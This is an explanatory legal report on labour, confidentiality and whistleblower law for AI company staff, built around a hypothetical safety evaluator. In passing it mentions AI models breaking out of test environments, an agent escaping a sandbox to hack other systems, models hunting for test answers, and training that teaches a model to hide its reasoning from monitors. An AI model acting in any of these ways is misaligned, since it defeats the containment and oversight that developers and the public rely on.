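A company can also deter workers through its handbook. The NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* explains the Board's current test for workplace rules, which comes from the 2023 case *Stericycle*. The general counsel must first prove that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The rule is then presumed unlawful unless the employer proves that it advances a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not protect that interest.

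If an AI company forbids its staff to discuss "internal matters" with outsiders, an employee could easily read this as a ban on talking to a union or a reporter about pay. The company has a strong interest in protecting model weights and unreleased research, but it could protect them with a rule that names them, so the broad rule would probably fail the test.

That test may not last. For about a year, until January 2026, the Board had too few members to decide cases. It gained a 3–1 Republican majority in August, and by custom it needs three votes to overturn precedent. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked it to overrule *Stericycle* (Carey, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, 2026), though she told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. The new majority first changed precedent on 23 September 2026, in a decision on employees who behave abusively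 during protected activity. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) explains that the Board now asks whether the employer punished the protected activity or would have punished the abuse anyway. A researcher who insults an executive while protesting therefore has less protection than before.

*Stericycle* was still the law in early December, but Carey had already made it harder to use. In her February memo, *Case Handling Guidance* (Carey, 2026), she told regional offices to settle or drop cases that challenged a rule with no sign that the employer had enforced it, and to concentrate on obvious violations such as a ban on discussing wages. She also expects people who file a charge to have evidence ready within two weeks. In *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, Boyle (2026) accuses the agency of making complaints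 harder to file when it should be asking for more staff. Carey says her approach has cut the backlog of uninvestigated cases by more than half.

Employers may also restrict organising on their own systems. The Board has upheld a Tesla rule limiting the use of company technology at a New York plant where workers were organising, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. The Board relied on a 2019 ruling that Carey has decided not to challenge. An AI company can probably keep petitions off its email and chat systems if it treats other non-work messages the same way.

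### Is a dangerous product a working condition?

Section 7 clearly covers complaints about pay, hours or monitoring. It is much less clear whether it covers warnings about a model's danger to the public, and two Supreme Court cases support different answers.

In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects workers who try to improve their lot through outside channels, including appeals to legislators. Workers at a Texas paper company had wanted to hand out a union newsletter. One part urged them to write to legislators about a state constitutional provision that weakened unions. Another criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage, although the workers already earned more than that wage. The company refused, arguing that section 7 covers only disputes that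 an employer has the power to resolve. The court accepted that the connection to workers' interests as employees can become too remote for protection, but did not say at what point.

*Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually known as *Jefferson Standard*, arose from a contract dispute at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina. Some of the station's picketing technicians distributed 5,000 handbills headed "Is Charlotte a second-class city?", which attacked the quality of its programmes. The company dismissed ten technicians, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as punishment for disloyalty, noting that the handbills mentioned neither the union nor the dispute. Under later decisions, workers' appeals to the public are protected only if they make clear that there is a labour dispute and are not too disloyal, reckless or dishonest.

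AI researchers can reasonably argue that safety is part of their working conditions. If a company tells its evaluators to approve a model they have had no time to test, it has changed their duties, and they may take the blame when something goes wrong. Staff also work alongside the models, and some models have broken out of test environments. The workers in *Eastex* had only an indirect interest in the minimum wage, but that was enough for the law to protect them.

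An employer would answer that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon threatens everyone, so a researcher who warns about it is acting as a citizen, not as an employee. Health care cases support this argument. In 2004 the Board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they were acting for the residents, not the staff.

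Workers who connect a danger to their working conditions may still lose legal protection. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis, who wanted paid sick leave, put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. They made their labour dispute clear, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that their attack on the product was so disloyal that they lost their protection.

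The employer has the stronger argument when a warning is only about the public. The researchers have a better case if several of them object to an instruction they were given, such as an order to sign off on tests that nobody ran, and raise it with the company or a legislator without attacking the product in front of customers. The present Board is unlikely to read section 7 generously. One of the memos rescinded in 2025 had encouraged a broad reading of "mutual aid or protection".

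### Flyers, an open letter and a lone researcher

Meta's staff had the strongest case. They protested together against the recording of their computer use, a subject central to section 7 because the company was collecting data from their own work shortly before layoffs. According to Reuters' *Meta employees protest against mouse tracking tech at US offices*, the flyers and petition stated that the law protects workers who organise to improve their conditions. That was correct for most staff, but not for any supervisors who signed.

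Under *Eastex*, employees may normally hand out such material in nonworking areas in their own time. This rule favours the flyers on vending machines and in toilets, but Meta could object to those in meeting rooms. Signatories could also speak up for agency staff, because section 7 lets employees support other companies' employees.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

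The signatories acted together, and *Eastex* protects appeals to government. They didn't attack any employer's product, so an accusation of disloyalty would be weak. But they wrote about risks to society and did not mention pay, jobs or working conditions. A lawyer could correctly reply that automating AI research means automating the signatories' own jobs, and saying so in the letter would have helped them a good deal. Without that, the letter's connection to their jobs is probably too remote. California's ban on employers controlling workers' political activity suits the letter better, because the signatories were asking the government to act and the ban has no exception for supervisors.

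The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among the signatories, and under that exception none of them would count as an employee under section 7. Their signatures also made it safer for others to sign. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat staff who publicly opposed its policy.

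A researcher who speaks alone has the least protection under section 7. If Ines posts about the blank column without consulting anyone, she is not acting with or for her colleagues, and her subject is public safety, so an employer could attack her claim on both grounds. In 2023 the Board decided to consider all the circumstances when judging whether one person's act is concerted, which gives lone workers some chance of protection. Carey wants the Board to abandon that approach, according to National Law Review's *On the Chopping Block* (2026).

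Ines could improve her position by talking to colleagues first. If three evaluators tell their manager that they can't do their jobs properly because the company is skipping tests, they are acting together about their work. If she is acting alone and believes the danger is serious, whistleblower law is likely to protect her better, because it doesn't require her to act with others.

### Unions at Google DeepMind and elsewhere

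In the US, 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other industries, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The most advanced union campaign at a leading AI company is at Google DeepMind in London.

Members of the Communication Workers Union at Google voted in May 2026 to seek recognition, with 98% in favour, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). They object to the Israeli and American militaries using Google's AI. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop working on significant improvements to products such as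 Gemini.

On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied for a ballot at Google DeepMind to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles union recognition disputes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, a union official said management had treated earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that about 1,200 employees would vote soon, and that the unions would win if more voted yes than no.

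If the unions win, they may still struggle to get what their members want most. When the committee imposes recognition, British law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to go further. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is making this argument, and it appears to be right. The law also protects a strike only if it is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. Staff would have a stronger legal position refusing to do military work themselves than striking over who may buy Gemini. Their main leverage is that DeepMind would find them hard to replace.

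Other campaigns are at an earlier stage. In November, the Prospect union reached an agreement that lets it speak to Google's staff across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). British Meta employees began a union drive in the spring, complaining about surveillance and having to train the systems meant to replace them. At Anthropic, some staff are interested in organising, partly because they worry about how the company's governance concentrates power, but the only source for this is an anonymous DeepMind employee whom Steinhorn interviewed.

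## Confidentiality agreements and what they cannot forbid

A worker who talks to colleagues or joins a union is still bound by her contract. Technology companies commonly require staff to agree to secrecy before they start work, and the duty usually continues after they leave. Some have also asked departing staff for a further promise of silence.

### What staff sign

Ines would have signed a confidentiality agreement (NDA) when she joined, a contract that forbids disclosing an employer's non-public information. OpenAI combines this with an invention assignment, which gives the company ownership of what staff invent in their jobs. If Ines designs a better safety test at work, she can't take it to her next employer. California lets employees keep inventions they make in their own time without the company's equipment or secrets, unless the inventions relate to the company's business.

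In an exit agreement, signed at the end of a job, the employer usually offers severance pay and the worker gives up the right to sue in return. The agreement may include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. An NDA would stop Ines from revealing test scores, and a non-disparagement clause would also stop her from telling a reporter that the company's published safety report is thin.

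Employees who hold equity have more to lose by speaking out. OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 staff an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). Staff cannot freely sell shares in a private company, so they may depend on their employer's goodwill for years after leaving. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not sell his $700,000 of shares until the end of the waiting period after the company's stock market listing.

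### OpenAI's exit papers

In 2024 OpenAI told staff who resigned that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep equity they had already earned. Some had only seven days to sign after receiving it, according to Business Insider, citing Vox. The company offered nothing new in return.

Under the release that OpenAI (2024) used, a departing employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. She could discuss the agreement's terms with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of them repeated the terms. The release counted the company's "philosophies", staffing and policies as secrets alongside its technology. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back her equity and recover its legal costs.

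On paper, exceptions in OpenAI's release let former staff give information to any state or federal agency and keep any labour rights that the law doesn't allow workers to waive. But they gave up any whistleblowing claims they could legally waive, and any money from a case that an agency brought on their behalf.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of OpenAI's policy staff, refused to sign when he resigned that year. He had lost confidence that the company would be responsible in building artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, he wrote that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was still under the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

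Vox revealed the exit terms in mid-May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter as writing that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published papers signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023 that gave OpenAI's holding company sweeping power over former employees' equity. Altman may not have read them closely, but it is harder to believe that the company's leaders in general didn't know, since the resignation letter stating the 60-day condition carried the name of its general counsel, Jason Kwon.

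OpenAI backed down on 23 May, telling former staff in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" vested equity, whether or not they had signed. That should have covered Kokotajlo too. OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Kwon apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

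The secrecy had also made it hard for outsiders to interpret former employees' silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, argued that a former safety researcher who never criticised the company might have had no complaints, or might have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections deal with illegal conduct, whereas no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

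- **Criticism:** no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no interference with vested equity as punishment for it.
- **Anonymous reporting:** a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open discussion:** freedom to raise such concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- **Last resort:** no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

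The letter gave few details of the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributed this partly to agreements the signatories had accepted as a condition of their jobs. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

On 14 July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and secrecy agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms, according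 to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The release partly supports both sides. It allowed reports to agencies, but a departing employee could easily have read its waiver of money from agency cases as covering an SEC award.

### What has changed since

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity but had included them in standard severance agreements. It said it was removing them and promised not to enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI ended a vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025, so they should lose less if they leave early.

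Ho's departure suggests that former OpenAI staff now feel freer to speak. Within a day of announcing it, while holding shares he couldn't sell, he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued. But he was writing about share prices, and a researcher who wants to describe an unreleased model still has to consider the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined.

These changes are voluntary. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law that had let it propose such terms, so another company could still try them. They think a court might well refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still silence her. A bill before Congress would therefore make waivers of the whistleblower rights it grants unenforceable.

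### Reports to the SEC

The oldest relevant federal limit on these contracts is SEC Rule 21F-17. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities law violation. The ban includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, unless the agreement covers a lawyer's work for a client.

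An employer can break Rule 21F-17 without punishing anyone. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* describes the first such case, in which the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 in 2015. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could dismiss them for discussing the subject of their interviews without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from contacting it. So OpenAI's point that it never took back equity wouldn't be a complete defence.

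The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let staff report to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award.

Rule 21F-17 covers only securities law. A dangerous model doesn't breach that law, but lying to investors about its safety tests might. So the rule would help Ines if her company had told investors that it ran the missing test.

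### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides a second protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a person is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Nor is a person liable for including the secret in a court filing under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity, which is unusual in American whistleblower law.

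Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or its legal fees under the act from an employee it failed to notify.

In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania became the first to grant the immunity, according to Winston & Strawn. The court granted it to a dismissed manager who had sued her employer for discrimination, after the employer counterclaimed that she had passed its trade secrets to her lawyer.

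The immunity doesn't excuse someone who breaks into files she has no right to open. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so a danger that breaks no law isn't enough. And since it covers only trade secret law, the employer might still sue for breach of contract.

### California and the Labor Board

California restricts secrecy clauses more directly. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code bars employers from using non-disparagement or exit agreements to stop staff disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including acts an employee reasonably believes are illegal. Employers must give workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids any rule that prevents employees from reporting a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. Employers may still protect trade secrets that don't involve unlawful acts. Both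 sections, like the federal immunity, do little to protect someone reporting a danger that no law forbids.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks labour law merely by offering a severance agreement broad enough to make workers give up their section 7 rights. One clause in that case banned statements that "could disparage or harm the image of Employer" (Sidley, 2023). The ruling doesn't cover supervisors, and it protects speech about working conditions better than warnings to the public.

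The Board applied *McLaren* again in April 2026, when it still lacked the votes to overturn precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. Carey has asked the Board to overrule both *McLaren* and *Stericycle*. She argues that only an explicit, overly broad waiver of section 7 rights should be unlawful, according to Mondaq's *New NLRB General Counsel Signals Sweeping Changes To Biden-Era Labor Precedent*. OpenAI's 2024 non-disparagement clause would probably pass that test, because it expressly preserved those rights. On 19 November The Legal 500 still listed *McLaren* among the precedents under challenge.

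### A test result and a model design

Suppose Ines's team runs the missing test, and the model gives a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The company releases the model anyway and tells investors that it passed every safety test. Ines has two files that she opened as part of her job. One contains the test result, and the other describes the model's architecture and training in enough detail to help a rival build something similar.

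| Recipient | The test result | The model design |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Protected as a report of possible investor fraud | Immunity is possible, but only for what the report needs |
| Her own lawyer | Protected if she shares it in confidence to report the suspected fraud | The same, though a lawyer will rarely need it at first |
| Congress | Probably protected under trade secret law if she shares it in confidence | Possibly protected, but hard to justify |
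| Journalist | No trade secret immunity, and a likely breach of contract | Lawsuit likely, prosecution possible |
| Outside safety researcher | The same as for a journalist, unless the company has authorised it | Lawsuit likely, with a greater risk of prosecution if the researcher works for a rival |

The SEC needs to know what the test found, when the company learned of it and what it told investors, but not how to build the model. The model's design might matter if it caused the danger, for example if the training method had taught the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Ines could then describe that method and leave out the rest of the design.

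Protection for disclosures to Congress is less certain. Members of Congress and their staff are probably "government officials" for trade secret immunity, but Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements, argues that restrictive NDAs deter disclosures to Congress as well as to federal agencies, according to his office.

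Journalists and outside researchers are the riskiest recipients because they are neither officials nor lawyers. A newspaper may publish what it receives, and the information can't be made secret again. An outside researcher might understand the result better than any official, but could also use the design in their own work or work for a competitor.

Stealing trade secrets is a crime only if the person intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intends or knows that the theft will harm the owner. Warning a newspaper doesn't fit that description well, but giving a design to a rival's researcher might. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 15 if the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Even without a prosecution, the company could sue Ines or dismiss her for leaking.

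Ines can still give a journalist her opinion of the company's published safety report if she has signed no non-disparagement clause and doesn't draw on confidential information. If the company has broken no law, she also loses the trade secret immunity for her report to an official, and would need a whistleblower statute that protects reports of danger even when no law was broken.

### The case for secrecy

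Companies have good reasons to keep model designs secret. A stolen design, like stolen weights, can give someone a powerful model without the safeguards. A hostile government could use such a model for cyberattacks or weapons research. Even a test result may be dangerous if it includes the prompts that got past the model's defences. Bullock and Arnold, who support stronger whistleblower protection, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

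These reasons justify protecting designs, but not OpenAI's ban on criticism, which applied even to people who had revealed no secrets. Many critics also accept limits on what whistleblowers may disclose. In their August 2024 *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo backed a California bill that protected disclosures only to government officials and let companies redact sensitive information from published safety plans. They called this a careful balance. The governor later vetoed the bill.

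The harder disagreement is about what should happen when officials receive a warning and do nothing. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted staff to be free to go public at that point, even with confidential information. A company could fairly object that each employee would then decide for herself when the official process had failed, perhaps on partial evidence. An independent body that could see both the employee's evidence and the company's reply would address much of that objection.

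## Whistleblower law in the United States

An engineer who reports suspected fraud by her company can usually find an American law that protects her, but she has much less protection if she reports dangerous conduct that no law forbids.

Suppose Ines works in San Francisco for a company that is about to test how well an unreleased agent can hack. The test environment should keep the agent off the internet, but Ines notices that the agent can still reach a server for downloading software. She expects it to get out through that server and break into other companies' systems. No statute specifies how AI companies must build test environments. She tells her manager, who says the test will start on Monday anyway, so she writes to California's attorney general. Six weeks later the company dismisses her for opening files outside her project.

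*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as its example. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and told the government.

### The six parts of a claim

Ines's letter was a protected disclosure only if the law covers its subject and recipient and her belief was reasonable. To win, she must also be in a position the law protects and connect the letter to her dismissal. The remedy also has to be worth the trouble of suing.

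The table sets out five laws in force and one bill, S. 1792, that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who | Subject | Recipient | Belief | Causation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authority, manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Contributing factor | Damages, interim court orders, legal fees |
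| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Breach of any law or regulation | Any government agency, manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Contributing factor | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and many freelancers, current or former | Breach of law, or danger to public health or safety | Supervisor first, then any public body | Reasonable belief | Dismissal "because" of the report | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
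| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud, or breach of SEC rules | Federal agency, Congress or supervisor | Reasonable belief | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC | Breach of securities law | SEC | Reasonable belief | Dismissal "because" of the report | Reinstatement, double back pay |
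| S. 1792 (bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breach of federal law, unanswered danger, or weak security against theft | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress or supervisor | Reasonable belief | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

The contributing-factor standard is fairly easy to meet. Ines has to show that her letter more likely than not played some part in the decision, and the date the company first opened her prompt log might be enough. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Supreme Court held that a worker doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

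That second step is especially important at a company that logs prompts, since a year of anyone's prompts probably contains some small breach of the rules. Employers have an easier defense in New York, where they can show that they acted on other grounds and the statute doesn't require clear and convincing evidence.

### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of the law, even when making such reports is part of their job, according to the text FindLaw publishes. It would not normally help Ines, because her company's plan doesn't break any rule.

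Section 1102.5 bars an employer from retaliating against someone because it believes she "may disclose" information, a situation that prompt logs make more likely. Suppose Ines thought her company was breaking the law, asked its assistant whether she could be fired for telling a regulator, and was fired that afternoon. She would have a claim even though she had reported nothing. SB 53 protects only people who have made a disclosure. Section 1102.5 also protects employees whose relatives blew the whistle, which is useful in a city where couples often both work in AI.

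SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends protection to some reports of danger that involve no breach of law. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "covered employee" can use the extension. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of model weights that causes loss and a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

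LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, says it is not yet clear how broadly this definition applies. It could cover anyone involved in information security, or only the safety team. Ines assesses safety tests, so she would almost certainly qualify. The engineer who runs the download server might not, although he would know more about the hole than she does.

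The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
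- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An escaping agent is clearly the kind of danger the law covers, but the danger may not be large enough to qualify. The models in the OpenAI incident went looking for the answers to a test, and it would be hard to argue that this put a billion dollars at risk. Ines would have a stronger case if she had seen the agent disable the kind of software that hospitals or power companies use. LawAI points out that, as the law stands, a danger to 49 people doesn't count, and nor do hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person orders the model to carry out, however large. Researchers can rarely put a number on a new kind of risk, so these thresholds will probably deter some people who would have qualified for protection.

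Ines has a better argument if her company has publicly committed to isolating agents during dangerous tests. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the company's framework includes that commitment, running this test would breach the framework and therefore state law. Ines could report the breach under SB 53 without proving how much damage the agent might do. The server engineer could report it too, because section 1102.5 lets any employee report a breach of the law. Ines should read what the company has published before writing to anyone.

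A fired whistleblower who sues may get her job back before the case ends. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a court can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

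SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Companies have a lot of freedom in designing it, but they must:

- update the reporter every month on the investigation and what the company has done;
- share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses;
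- tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year that staff acknowledge.

The channel may not keep reports anonymous. LawAI expects companies to be able to work out who wrote many of them, and nothing in SB 53 explicitly forbids companies to try. If Ines asked the company's assistant to help her draft the report, the draft would be in her log. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

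SB 53's fines for retaliation are too small to deter a large company. The maximum is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches, so any real deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Ines's letter might be protected without affecting Monday's test.

### New York and Illinois

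New York's law suits Ines's case better. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects workers who report any practice they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, significant harm to even one person is enough. Section 740 also protects people who refuse to take part, so Ines could decline to run the test herself. Section 1102.5 protects a refusal only when the activity would be illegal.

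Before going to a public body, a New York worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The worker can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects her employer to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. Ines told her manager, who said the test would go ahead, so she should meet this requirement. She might find it harder to show a danger to public safety, since an agent that steals test answers harms a company, whereas one that could shut down a hospital's computers threatens the public.

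A worker fired for whistleblowing would have two years to sue. A court can order the company to rehire her, pay her lost wages and, if the retaliation was wilful, pay punitive damages. But it can also make her pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds no protection for whistleblowers. A draft would have protected employees who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). None of the ten section headings in the rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, concerns whistleblowers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's detailed summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*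 (2026), also lists no such protection.

Section 740 already covers more people and more dangers than SB 53 does, which limits the effect of the omission. The RAISE Act gives New York workers more breaches to report, because it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's financial regulator must also set up a way for the public to report these incidents.

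Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, and workers there have a good general whistleblower statute. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state whose general law goes beyond reports of illegal conduct, but the Illinois law does too. Ines would therefore have a stronger claim in Chicago than in San Francisco, where most of the leading companies are.

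### Securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, other specified frauds or breaches of SEC rules. A worker must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the worker can go to federal court.

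The Labor Department first read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for AIWI and another campaign group, reports that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. The act therefore covers American staff at Meta, Microsoft and Google, and at Google's subsidiaries.

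Anthropic's employees gain the same protection once the registration of its shares takes effect, normally just before trading starts. The company's October 2026 filing to go public did not by itself give them that protection.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies and is more generous. A worker can go straight to federal court, usually has six years to sue, and can recover twice her lost pay. The SEC also pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012.

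The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC, which excludes employees who report only to their employer. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC, and he missed the deadline to file a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. He sued under Dodd-Frank, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC.

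The ruling disadvantages employees who report internally first, as most whistleblowers do and most companies say they prefer. Sarbanes-Oxley still protects an employee of a listed company who does so. An employee of a private AI company may have no protection under either Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank unless she writes to the SEC before her employer retaliates.

Both acts are nearly useless to Ines unless her company has misled investors, for example by telling them that it runs all its tests in isolation.

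### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers employees and independent contractors, current and former, and protects reports on three subjects:

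- a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or otherwise.

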